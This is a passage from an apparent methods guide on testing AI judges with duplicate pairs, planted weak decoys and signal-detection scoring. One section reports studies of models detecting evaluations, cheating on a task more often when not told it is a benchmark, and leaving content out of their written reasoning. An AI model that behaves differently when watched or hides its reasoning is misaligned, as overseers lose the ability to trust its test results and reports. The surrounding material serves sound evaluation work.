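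A control that compares identical answers can mislead if some of the answers are blank. Llama-3.1-8B correctly tied all 40 pairs of identical real answers, but it named a winner in all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs that contained only spaces. Pooling the three groups would suggest that the model picks a winner between identical answers two times in three, when it did so only for blank ones.

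Comparing exact copies tests whether a judge invents differences. To find out how small a real difference a judge can detect, Usami and colleagues built a series of answers for each of ten tasks with five requirements apiece. Each answer in a series meets all the requirements the previous one met, plus one more. For a project proposal, successive answers might add a question, a method, a sample, a budget and a timetable. The later answer in any pair is therefore better on the checklist, however the requirements are weighted. At the largest gap, the better answer was four words shorter in all ten tasks, so a preference for longer answers could not explain a judge choosing it.

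All three models the researchers tested chose the better answer every time when it met five more requirements than the other. When it met only one more, Llama-3.1-8B chose it 61% of the time, Qwen2.5-32B 94% and Qwen2.5-14B 100%. The researchers also included 60 pairs in which both answers met the same requirements in different words. Qwen2.5-14B named a winner in 99% of those comparisons, Llama-3.1-8B in all of them and Qwen2.5-32B in 25.8%, so Qwen2.5-14B's perfect score isn't enough to show that it is the best judge of the three.

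They showed each of these pairs in both orders, which helps explain the false preferences. Llama-3.1-8B chose the same position both times in 58 of the 60 pairs, so it was mostly responding to position. Qwen2.5-14B did so in 32 pairs, but in 27 others it chose the same answer both times. Some of those 27 choices may reflect a real difference in quality, since two answers can meet the same requirements and still differ in clarity.

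All three models had called a tie on every pair of identical real answers, so the duplicate test is evidently easy to pass. To see why, suppose a judge estimates how much better one answer is than the other and names a winner only if the estimate exceeds some threshold. For exact copies the estimate should be zero, so any threshold above zero produces a tie. But a judge with a very high threshold also calls a tie between a good answer and a slightly worse one. In the extreme case, a judge that always answers "tie" passes the duplicate test without ever identifying a better answer.

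Stricter instructions can make a judge declare more ties. When Usami and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-32B a stricter prompt, its rate of false preferences between reworded answers of equal quality fell from 25.8% to zero. But its success at detecting a difference of one requirement also fell, from 94% to 50%, because it now called many of those pairs ties. A higher threshold for stating a preference would produce this pattern, but the result doesn't prove that the model's underlying ability to distinguish the answers was unchanged. The evidence also comes from one model and ten invented tasks.

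The main study used 102 questions from RewardBench 2, a public benchmark that pairs each question with preferred and rejected answers. The questions covered six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For each question, the judge compared the preferred answer with an exact copy of itself and, separately, with a rejected answer of similar length. Under one set of instructions, the judge was to choose the response that better answered the request. Under a stricter set, it was to name a winner only if one response had a material advantage, and otherwise to call a tie.

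| Judge and instructions | Preferences between copies | Chose the better answer | Called a tie | Chose the worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 168 of 204 (82%) | 1 | 35 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, strict | 0 of 102 | 120 of 204 (59%) | 67 | 16 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, neutral | 0 of 102 | 178 of 204 (87%) | 3 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, strict | 0 of 102 | 162 of 204 (79%) | 14 | 28 |

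(One strict reply from Qwen2.5-32B was unreadable and counts as a failure.)

Usami and colleagues had set two requirements in advance, each to be met with 95% confidence. The judge had to prefer one copy to the other less than 5% of the time and choose the better answer at least 75% of the time. All four combinations met the first requirement. Both judges failed the second under strict instructions, though Qwen3.6-35B missed it by only half a percentage point.

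The two models failed in different ways under strict instructions. Qwen2.5-32B called far more ties but made fewer wrong choices, which could be worthwhile if wrong choices do serious harm. Qwen3.6-35B called more ties and also made more wrong choices, so caution alone doesn't explain its result.

A perfect record on the copies doesn't prove that false preferences never happen. If a judge makes no errors in *n* independent trials, the highest error rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

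1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With 102 pairs of copies, this is 2.9%. To rule out a rate of 5%, a tester needs at least 59 pairs and no errors.

The same 102 questions also produced the opposite result. Under neutral instructions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b chose the better answer 89% of the time, comfortably enough to pass, but it twice preferred one of two identical copies. That is an error rate of 2%, but with only 102 questions the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, so the model missed the first pass mark. Under strict instructions, gpt-oss-120b and a newer Qwen model both met both pass marks, so strict instructions do not always make a judge miss too many real differences.

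Overall results can also hide a judge's weakness on one kind of item. In a test with 485 new questions, Qwen3.5-35B never preferred one copy to the other and chose the better answer in 80% of comparisons under strict instructions. But on questions that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, it chose the better answer only 38% of the time. The "better" answer is the one the benchmark prefers, and Usami and colleagues did not check those labels against new human judgments.

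### Pairs that rest on expert opinion

A tester can't rank two research ideas by counting the requirements each one meets, and can only ask experts, who often disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) still tried to build usable pairs for *TASTE*, a benchmark that tests how well AI models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers.

Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers rated the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The four first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when counting only the preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion.

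The final benchmark contains 92 pairs, and also requires the two proposals in each pair to differ by at least two points. Other researchers agree with its labels an estimated 77% of the time. For 42 of the pairs, no researcher outside the original discussion had scored both proposals, so the estimate for those pairs is based on comparing scores from different people. On the other 50 pairs, agreement was 83%. The labels also depend heavily on a few people, and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92.

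The best AI model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and the others scored as low as about 41%. With so few pairs, each result has a margin of error of about ten points, and only Fable 5's result was distinguishable from chance. Fable 5 reached 60% only at maximum reasoning effort and scored 48% at low effort. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap with human researchers.

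A score of 60% is less damning than it would be in a test with certain answers, because a model with the taste of a typical expert would score about 77%, not 100%. Some of the answers counted as errors would be reasonable disagreements. But a model near 50% predicts these experts' preferences no better than chance, even on pairs chosen because one researcher saw a clear difference.

The proposals also differ in much more than quality, including their topics and methods, so a model can err for reasons that have little to do with judging research. Fable 5 was right about 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did far worse than chance on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question, although they were instructed not to. When the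 researchers hid the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

A tester can avoid much of this by damaging one good proposal, as Thorne and colleagues did with their grant applications, instead of comparing two different ones. This method tests whether a judge notices specific flaws, but a proposal can be free of errors and still not be worth funding. TASTE tests whether the judge can recognise a more promising idea.

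### Choosing the better item and approving only good ones

Many of these tests show the judge both items and ask which is better. This is easier than ordinary reviewing, where the judge sees only one. A reviewer who sees "entirely at random" beside "by stated preference" knows where to look, but one who sees only the damaged proposal has to notice unaided that the patients are choosing their own groups.

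The comparison also shows only which proposal the judge prefers. Suppose a judge would give the original proposal 8.6 out of 10 and the damaged one 8.1, and approves anything above 6. It would rank the two correctly and approve both. A judge may also notice a flaw without penalising it. Doddapaneni and colleagues found that some judges correctly described the planted error in their explanation and still gave the damaged answer the same score as the original.

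Showing the items one at a time doesn't fully solve the problem if the tester still checks only which item scored higher. Baig and colleagues also had models score each proposal separately, to two decimal places, and checked whether the preferred proposal received the higher score. Fable 5 did almost as well as before, at 58%. But a model that gave every proposal between 4.50 and 4.99 out of 5 could get a perfect result on that test, even if half the proposals deserved a 2.

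The invented AI reviewer approves 96% of sound proposals and 75% of weak ones. If it treats damaged proposals like the weak ones it normally receives, it rejects the original in 4% of pairs and the damaged version in 25%, so it approves both in at least 71% of pairs. It might still pick the better version every time if it saw the two side by side. To find out whether the reviewer approves weak work, the tester has to submit each version separately, in a fresh conversation, and record the verdict the reviewer would give an ordinary applicant.

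## Planting weak items among real ones

A contrast pair shows whether a judge responds to a particular flaw. To find out how much weak work gets through in practice, a tester can plant weak items among the real ones. The judge reads them one at a time under its usual instructions. A planted item also doesn't need a better version to pair with, which helps because some proposals are weak throughout and no single edit would make them sound. But when the judge rejects a planted item, the tester has no matching version to show why.

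Airports have done this for years. Many countries require Threat Image Projection, which adds a picture of a gun or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, as Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) describe in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Screeners who spot the threat learn at once that it was fake, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain.

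### A scale of difficulty

Decoys can range from gibberish to work that only a specialist would fault. Suppose a city invites proposals for reducing missed appointments at its dental clinics, and an AI reviewer assesses them. The tester could write a decoy at each of five levels in that range.

| Level | Example proposal | What approval shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Empty or meaningless | "Attendance unfolds through the quiet geometry of care." | The verdict doesn't depend on the content, or the text never reached the judge |
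| 2. Generic filler | "We will tackle this important problem with innovative methods. Our experienced team will work closely with all partners and deliver on time." | The judge accepts the tone of a proposal in place of a plan |
| 3. Answers another question | "We will test whether a fluoride varnish prevents tooth decay, treating a random half of 600 children and counting new cavities after two years." | The judge doesn't check the work against the task |
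| 4. Fluent, with one fatal flaw | "We will send reminders to a random half of 4,000 patients. An appointment counts as missed if the patient confirmed it by replying to the reminder and then did not come." | The judge doesn't follow the plan closely enough to see that it can't work |
| 5. Faulty only to an expert | "We will send reminders to a random half of 400 patients, each with one appointment. We expect missed appointments to fall from 10% to 8%." | The judge lacks specialist knowledge or doesn't apply it |

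The fourth proposal fails because patients who get no reminder can't reply to one, so by this definition they never miss an appointment. The fifth has too few patients. A statistician would know that a study this size would detect a fall from 10% to 8% only about one time in ten.

Approving proposals at the first two levels is strong evidence that a judge approves indiscriminately, because any attentive reader would reject them. Approving one at the fifth level is weak evidence, because many competent people would approve it too. The BMJ's reviewers, for example, missed most of the major errors in each paper. A judge shows very little by rejecting gibberish and much more by rejecting a fifth-level proposal.

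The levels are ordered by how difficult people find them, and that order may not hold for an AI judge. Thorne and colleagues found that an AI reviewer may notice one kind of flaw and miss another. The tester should therefore report each level separately.

Pooling the levels can also make a judge look much better than it is. Suppose the tester plants 40 decoys, of which 20 are generic filler and 20 resemble the weak proposals people really submit. The example reviewer might reject all the filler and, as usual, a quarter of the others. It would then reject 25 of the 40 decoys, or 62.5%, while still approving three in four of the real weak proposals. Easy decoys help show how bad a judge is, but the tester should leave them out of any estimate of how much weak work gets through, unless real applicants also submit filler. Old proposals that experts rejected for poor quality are often the best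 decoys for that estimate.

### Checking that the flaw is real and can be found

Doctors can verify planted items in a way that reviewers of proposals cannot. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) into a hospital's ordinary screening work. Fifty came from women whose cancer had been confirmed by biopsy. The other 50 came from women who showed no sign of cancer for at least two years afterwards.

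No objective test can confirm that a project proposal is bad, so the tester needs people to judge it. These reviewers should not include the decoy's author, and they should see the decoy mixed with sound proposals, without knowing which is which. A couple of careful readers are enough for the first three levels. The fifth needs several specialists, and the tester should drop any decoy they disagree about. They may disagree often, as Baig and colleagues' researchers did.

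A flaw can be real but impossible for the judge to find. If the tester knows that the clinics' booking system can't send text messages, but nothing in the proposal shows this, a judge that approves the proposal has made no mistake. This is hard for the tester to notice, because a flaw looks obvious to anyone who already knows about it. The same thing happens when specialists review old mammograms of women who were later diagnosed with cancer. Estimates of how many cancers the original readers missed range from 10% to 35%, and Evans and colleagues note that these estimates depend partly on whether the specialists know about the later diagnosis.

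A tester can check that a decoy's flaw is detectable by giving the decoy to a few capable readers who don't know what the flaw is or whether there is one. If none of them finds it, the decoy can't show that a judge is careless. Evans and colleagues' study happens to include a check of this kind. The hospital's radiologists missed 15 of the 50 planted cancers. When six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory, all six found the same seven of those 15 cancers, and at least one found each of the other eight, so every missed cancer was visible.

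### How many weak items to plant

Those six radiologists missed 12% of the cancers in the laboratory, whereas the hospital's service had missed 30% of the same cancers during ordinary screening. The main difference, according to Evans and colleagues, was how often cancer appeared. Half the laboratory cases showed cancer, compared with about 1% of cases in the clinic during the study.

People searching for something miss it more often when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the first experiment on it, cutting the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025). Evans and colleagues' figures are very similar, but their two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study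 and that no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues argue that this should have made them less careful, not more, so it is unlikely to explain the result.

The usual explanation is a change in the criterion, meaning how much evidence people need before they report a target. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, write that earlier research consistently found that people who rarely see a target need more evidence, while their ability to tell targets from other things changes little. They also describe experiments in which the effect appeared only when people learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without that feedback, people sorting ambiguous items sometimes began to count more of them as targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) give a different cause in the title of their study, *Low prevalence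 targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

Because of this effect, planting too many weak items changes what a test of human judges measures. Becker and colleagues showed this with 102 students who searched for a letter T among shapes like the letter L. A T was present in 10% of the ordinary displays. For about half the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra displays among 250 ordinary ones. Each extra display contained a T and was followed by feedback, and together they raised the overall share with a T to 25%. The other students got a block of 50 extra displays halfway through, half of them with a T. Both groups found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays than they did without the extra ones. In a later experiment with two different targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays.

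Planted threats may make airport screeners more alert to real ones, which would help airports but make it harder for a tester to measure how alert screeners normally are. The benefit is also uncertain outside the laboratory. In a simulation of breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted cases did not improve detection over having two people read each image.

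All these studies are about people, and the effect may not carry over to AI judges. A model that reads each proposal in a fresh conversation can't learn how rare weak ones are, and its attention can't lapse over a long run of them. The closest evidence comes from the skewed worked examples in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, which show that apparent frequency can shift an AI judge's readiness to approve. But those examples were part of the instructions, not the work under review, so they don't show that AI judges miss more weak items when these are rare. A tester could find out by planting the same decoys in two batches, one mostly sound and one half weak, and having the judge read each batch in a single conversation.

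Until then, it is safe to plant decoys slowly. Evans and colleagues spread their 100 cases over nine months, which raised the share of screening cases with cancer only from about 0.3% to 1%. If the example reviewer handles 200 proposals a month, about 38 of them are weak. Adding ten decoys a month raises the share of weak proposals from 19% to 23% and yields 100 verdicts on decoys in ten months. Adding all 100 in one month would raise the share to 46%. When the judge reads every item in a fresh conversation, the tester can plant as many decoys as the budget allows, because no decoy can influence the verdict on another item.

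### Keeping planted items from standing out

A decoy that looks different from the real items tests whether the judge notices the difference. Length is the easiest feature to get wrong, since a tester in a hurry writes short decoys. Style is harder to match, and if people wrote the real proposals and a language model wrote the decoys, the judge may favour the decoys or mark them down because of the model's prose. File names, dates and missing attachments can also reveal a decoy.

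Evans and colleagues gave each planted mammogram a fictitious name, date of birth and identification number, but kept the woman's real year of birth, presumably because age matters to the diagnosis. They added the cases to the normal queue and blocked them from any official reading. Radiologists learned that a case was planted only when they tried to enter a final abnormal report. None reported recognising a planted case.

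The simplest way to make a convincing decoy is to start from real work. OpenAI similarly tests new models before release on past user conversations with identifying details removed, partly because models behave differently when they infer that someone is testing them (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, 2026). A tester could take a proposal that the city received in an earlier year, change the names and dates, and introduce the flaw. An AI reviewer with internet access could still find the original, as some of the BMJ's reviewers did, so unpublished work is safer.

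The tester can give a mixed batch to someone new and ask them to pick out the planted items. If they do better than chance by using cues other than the flaw itself, the planted items need more work. The tester should also plant some sound proposals, prepared in the same way as the weak ones. Like the harmless edit in a contrast pair, these show whether the judge is reacting to something other than the flaw.

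Someone must also keep a list of the planted items and remove them before the verdicts take effect, or the city might fund a project that doesn't exist.

### The other kind of decoy

In research on choice, "decoy" has a different meaning: an inferior option that nobody is supposed to pick, included only to change the choice between two others. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes the standard experiment, which Huber and colleagues introduced in 1982. One group chooses between two comparable options, the target and the competitor. A second group also sees a decoy, which is in every respect worse than the target but not in every respect worse than the competitor. The decoy makes people more likely to choose the target.

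Suppose the city can fund one of two sound study proposals. Proposal A costs $9,000 and covers 4,000 patients, while Proposal B costs $6,000 and covers 2,500. Some people would prefer the larger study and others the cheaper one. Now add Proposal C, which costs $10,000 and covers 3,500 patients. C is worse than A on both counts, but it covers more patients than B. Nobody should choose C, but its presence makes A look better.

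Language models can show the same bias. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between two job candidates, then added a third who was worse in every respect than one of them but not the other. The models then chose the candidate who was better than the third more often. Adding a candidate who was worse than both had little influence. The first experiment found no sign of the bias when GPT-4 was choosing a mechanical engineer.

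This matters when a tester plants weak items in a list that the judge reads as a whole. Gibberish is worse than everything else on the list, so it may do little harm. A damaged copy of a real proposal is riskier, because it is worse than its original but not necessarily worse than the other proposals. If both versions are on the list, the copy could make the judge favour the original, and another applicant might lose funding as a result. The hiring study measured choices by models that are now old, so it is unclear how much, if at all, a current judge's scores would change. Judging items one at a time avoids the problem. If the judge normally ranks whole lists, the tester can run each list with and without the planted item, use only the clean run for real decisions, and compare the two to see whether the other items' scores changed.

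### Judges that suspect a test

Human judges rarely suspect a well-made decoy, but AI models often consider whether someone is testing them. In December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, drawing on its pre-release tests of new models. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's Chinese news report on the findings, *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its thoughts.

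The 96% may not apply to decoys, because AISI was testing for misbehaviour, often in contrived situations such as an invitation to escape from a restricted computer environment. A mediocre proposal about dental appointments looks much more like ordinary work. A model can also consider that something might be a test without concluding that it is one, and neither necessarily changes what the model does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, distinguishes noticing a test from behaving differently because of it, and complains that Anthropic has published little about the second in Mythos 5.2.

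The evidence on whether suspicion changes behaviour is mixed. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. Its results improved when the stated purpose was correct and got worse when the stated purpose was wrong.

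peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Claude Fable 5.2, a close relative of Mythos 5.2, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of "agent behaviour". The same change made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added sentence hinted at the test's purpose as well as revealing that it was a test.

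The main danger with decoys is that the judge guesses their purpose. An AI reviewer that suspects it is being tested on whether it lets weak work through may read more strictly than usual, which will make its true negative rate look too high. Approval of a decoy is harder to dismiss as an effect of the test, since a judge that suspected this purpose would have strong reason to reject. But a judge that wrongly thinks it is being tested on how encouraging it is might approve more than it normally would.

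Reading the judge's reasoning for signs of suspicion has limited value, because a model that never mentions a test may still suspect one. AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to. The tester can measure the effect of suspicion more directly by submitting the same decoys and planted sound proposals in two separate conversations, one of which includes a sentence saying that this is a test of whether reviewers approve weak work. If the verdicts stay the same, suspicion probably matters little for this judge. If the added sentence leads the judge to reject more decoys but no more sound proposals, the judge can recognise weak work and ordinarily lets it through. If the judge rejects more of both, the sentence has mostly made it stricter.

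## Scoring yes-or-no verdicts

To score a judge, the tester counts its verdicts on sound and weak items separately. Suppose the example reviewer performs as usual on 100 sound proposals and 100 weak ones. Its verdicts fall into four groups.

| | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sound proposals | 96 correct approvals | 4 wrongful rejections |
| 100 weak proposals | 75 wrongful approvals | 25 correct rejections |

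The top row gives the true positive rate (96%) and the bottom row the true negative rate (25%). Each rate uses only its own row, so adding sound proposals to the test changes neither.

### Youden's J

The simplest way to combine the two rates is Youden's J, which comes from medical testing:

J = true positive rate + true negative rate − 1.

For the example reviewer, J is 0.96 + 0.25 − 1 = 0.21. This equals the share of sound proposals it approves minus the share of weak ones it approves, or 96% minus 75%. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that approves both kinds equally often has a J of 0, whether it approves everything, nothing or a random half. J is negative when the judge approves weak proposals more often than sound ones.

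J also shows how much of a real difference in quality shows up in the judge's approval rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) uses the two rates to derive that the difference in approval rates between two batches of work equals the difference in their shares of good items multiplied by J. Suppose 81% of this year's proposals are sound, compared with 61% of last year's. The example reviewer would approve 92% this year and 88% last year, so a 20-point improvement in quality would look like a 4-point improvement.

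Unlike agreement with experts, J doesn't depend on the share of good items in the pool, as long as the items of each kind stay equally hard to judge. Collot and colleagues show how this can change the choice of judge by comparing two judges on 1,000 AI answers, 83 of which broke a safety rule. The first caught 63 of the violations and wrongly flagged 133 harmless answers. The second caught 47 and wrongly flagged 69. The second judge has higher accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most answers are harmless and it wrongly flagged fewer of them, but the first has a higher J, 0.61 to 0.49.

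Which judge is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The first judge catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, and some users would not accept that trade. Using J means choosing to give the two rates equal weight.

J also doesn't show whether a judge tends to approve or reject. A harsh reviewer that approved only 25% of sound proposals and 4% of weak ones would have the same J as the example reviewer, 0.21, although authors would find the two very different.

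### Discriminability and the criterion

Signal detection theory describes both how well a judge separates sound proposals from weak ones and how much it leans toward approval or rejection. Psychologists developed the theory to study how people detect faint signals, and Paulhus and colleagues used its formulas to score people's claims to know items, some real and some invented. The theory assumes that the judge forms an impression of each proposal's quality and approves the proposal if the impression is good enough. Sound proposals make better impressions on average than weak ones, but the two sets of impressions overlap. In the simplest version, each set follows a bell curve, and the two curves are equally wide.

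Discriminability (d') is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and the criterion (c) is the position of the line above which the judge approves. Both are in units of the standard deviation, which measures a curve's width. The tester can't observe the judge's impressions, but can calculate both numbers from the approval rates using the normal quantile function, *z*. For a given share, *z* returns the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve to its left. Half the curve lies to the left of its centre, so *z*(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of a point one standard deviation above the centre, so *z*(0.84) is about 1, and *z*(0.16) is about −1. Spreadsheets have this function built in, usually as NORM.S.INV.

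The formulas are

d' = *z*(share of good items approved) − *z*(share of bad items approved)

c = −½ × [*z*(share of good items approved) + *z*(share of bad items approved)].

For the example reviewer, *z*(0.96) is 1.75 and *z*(0.75) is 0.67, so d' is about 1.08 and c is about −1.21. A c of 0 would put the line halfway between the two curves. The reviewer's line is so far below the halfway point that most weak proposals clear it too.

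| Judge | Sound approved | Weak approved | J | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example reviewer | 96% | 75% | 0.21 | 1.08 | −1.21 |
| Same d', neutral criterion | 70.5% | 29.5% | 0.41 | 1.08 | 0 |
| Harsh reviewer | 25% | 4% | 0.21 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| Approves 90% of everything | 90% | 90% | 0 | 0 | −1.28 |

With a neutral criterion, shown in the second row, the example reviewer would approve about 70% of sound proposals and 30% of weak ones. That is mediocre but much more informative than its present verdicts. The judge in the last row is about as lenient as the example reviewer but has no discriminability. Moving its criterion would change how many proposals it approves, but it would still approve sound and weak ones at equal rates.

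J is 0.21 in the first row and 0.41 in the second, although the two judges are equally able to tell sound items from weak ones. A fall in J can therefore mean that a judge has become less able to tell them apart, or only that its criterion has moved further from neutral.

The meaning of a lower c depends on what a paper counts as a "yes". Here it means that the judge approves more readily. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) counts a refusal as the "yes", so a lower c means that the model refuses more readily. Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models safe and unsafe requests under different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message. All 13 refused more readily when the prompt stressed refusing than when it stressed answering. Changes in d' were smaller, and their direction varied between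 models. The study tested refusing requests, not reviewing work, and the three proprietary models were given only about 30 requests each, but it suggests that instructions can move a model's criterion without making it much better at telling cases apart.

The formula for d' fails for a judge that approves every sound item, because *z* is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual remedy adds 0.5 to each group's count of approvals and 1 to its total number of items before calculating the rates. This can give a misleading d' if the groups differ in size. A judge that approved all of 100 sound proposals and all of 30 weak ones would get a d' of 0.44 from the correction alone. With equal groups, it would get the correct value of 0.

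The second problem is that the formula assumes the two curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this assumption on three small models, using their confidence in their own answers to trivia questions. Confidence in correct answers consistently varied more than confidence in wrong ones. If the example reviewer's impressions behaved similarly, with the curve for weak proposals only 60% as wide as the one for sound proposals, a stricter line that let through 30% of the weak proposals would still let through about 85% of the sound ones, compared with the 70% predicted by the equal-width formula. The tester can't tell which figure is right from a single pair of approval rates, and would need ratings on a scale with several steps or verdicts under instructions of varying strictness.

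### How far to trust the result of a decoy test

Another set of 100 decoys would probably not produce exactly 25 rejections. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. The textbook interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, but it works badly for small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 items and found that this interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. It also has zero width when a judge gets every item right or every item wrong, even though a short test can't establish that the true rate is exactly 100% or 0%.

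The Wilson interval avoids this. Bowyer and colleagues recommend it for yes-or-no results, as does *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). For *x* rejections in *n* decoys, with *k* = 1.96, its limits are

[*x* + *k*²/2 ± *k* × √(*x*(*n* − *x*)/*n* + *k*²/4)] / (*n* + *k*²).

Anglin (2026) explains in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* that the centre of this interval is the rate the tester would get by adding about two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data. The addition makes little difference unless the test is small. With 25 rejections in 100 decoys, the interval for the true negative rate runs from about 18% to 34%. The example reviewer is clearly poor at stopping weak proposals, but the test can't show whether it stops one in five or one in three. Narrowing the interval to about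 five percentage points either side would take nearly 300 decoys.

The same test gives a range for J of about 0.12 to 0.31, so the reviewer can distinguish sound proposals from unsound ones to some degree. The estimate of d' is less reliable, because *z* changes steeply near 0% and 100%. If the reviewer had approved 98 of the sound proposals instead of 96, J would have risen only from 0.21 to 0.23, but d' would have risen from 1.08 to 1.38.

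A perfect result is also uncertain. If a judge approves none of 30 decoys, the formula used earlier for identical copies, 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), gives an upper limit of 9.5% on the rate at which it approves weak items. Splitting the decoys into levels of difficulty makes each level's result less certain. With only ten decoys at a level, the upper limit is 26% even if the judge approves none of them.

### Variants of one item count for less

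Rewording existing decoys adds less information than writing new ones, because a judge that misses a flaw in one wording will probably miss it in the others. Twenty flawed proposals, each in five wordings, produce 100 verdicts, but if the judge always treats the five wordings alike, the test contains only 20 independent results. A true negative rate of 25% would then have an interval from about 11% to 47%, instead of the 18% to 34% that 100 independent verdicts would give.

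Most cases fall between these extremes. *GYROval* (2026) gives a formula from survey sampling for how much the evidence shrinks. The tester divides the number of verdicts by

1 + *ρ* × (*m* − 1),

where *m* is the number of variants per item and *ρ* is the correlation between verdicts on variants of the same item. With five variants and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 3, so 100 verdicts are worth about 33.

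The effect can be large in real tests. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and found that treating the questions as unrelated made the standard error of a model's score three times too small. The mistake can be worse when the results are perfect. Suppose a judge approves none of thirty decoys, but the decoys are five wordings each of six proposals. If the judge treats the wordings alike, it may still approve up to 39% of such proposals.

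Repeated verdicts on identical text have the same problem. Miller advises averaging the repeats for each item, then calculating the uncertainty from the differences between items. Decoys can also be related without sharing any text. Twenty different proposals that all lack a comparison group mainly test whether the judge notices missing comparison groups. Statistical corrections for related items exist, but Bowyer and colleagues found the standard one unreliable in small tests. Writing new, unrelated decoys is therefore usually a better use of time than rewording old ones.

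The tester compares the two versions in a contrast pair with each other, so it helps that they are related. Anything they share that makes the proposal easy or hard to approve largely cancels out. The pair still counts as one item.

### How a plausible explanation makes judges more lenient

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested fourteen AI judges on answers to 180 questions about medical images, charts and pictures that tend to provoke made-up answers. GPT-5.4 mini answered 84 of the questions correctly and 96 incorrectly. The judges saw each image, question and answer, but no reference solution, and labelled the answer definitely correct, probably correct, probably incorrect or definitely incorrect. Cai and colleagues counted the first two labels as acceptance.

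The judges saw each answer on its own and with explanations that supported it, even when it was wrong. One was a plain justification written after the fact. Another was the reasoning GPT-5.4 mini produced with its answer, and a third was a version rewritten to be persuasive. One control was a vacuous explanation, generic text about "carefully examining the image" that supported no particular answer. The other was a mismatched explanation, taken from a different question of the same kind.

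| Shown with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Difference (J × 100) | Change in c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 42.4% | 23.3% | 19.1 | – |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 17.1 | −0.39 |
| Original reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 16.9 | −0.45 |
| Persuasive version | 29.9% | 12.6% | 17.3 | −0.39 |
| Vacuous explanation | 45.5% | 25.1% | 20.4 | +0.08 |
| Mismatched explanation | 74.5% | 54.0% | 20.5 | +0.95 |

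The three plausible explanations lowered the rate at which judges rejected wrong answers by 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points. Ordinary justifications lowered it as much as text written to persuade. Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 58.3% to between 56.4% and 56.7%. With a plain justification, the average judge accepted about 12 more of the 96 wrong answers but also about nine more of the 84 correct ones, so it lost only three correct verdicts in 180. One judge, Gemma 3 27B, became more accurate while rejecting fewer wrong answers.

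The change appears in the criterion, which moved towards acceptance in 12 of the 14 judges, and the 95% intervals for the average shift exclude zero. Average d' rose by 0.04 to 0.09, but the intervals for that rise include zero. For plain justifications the interval runs from −0.16 to +0.26, so a modest change in either direction remains possible. J also barely moved, so tracking only J would have missed the extra wrong answers almost as completely as tracking only accuracy.

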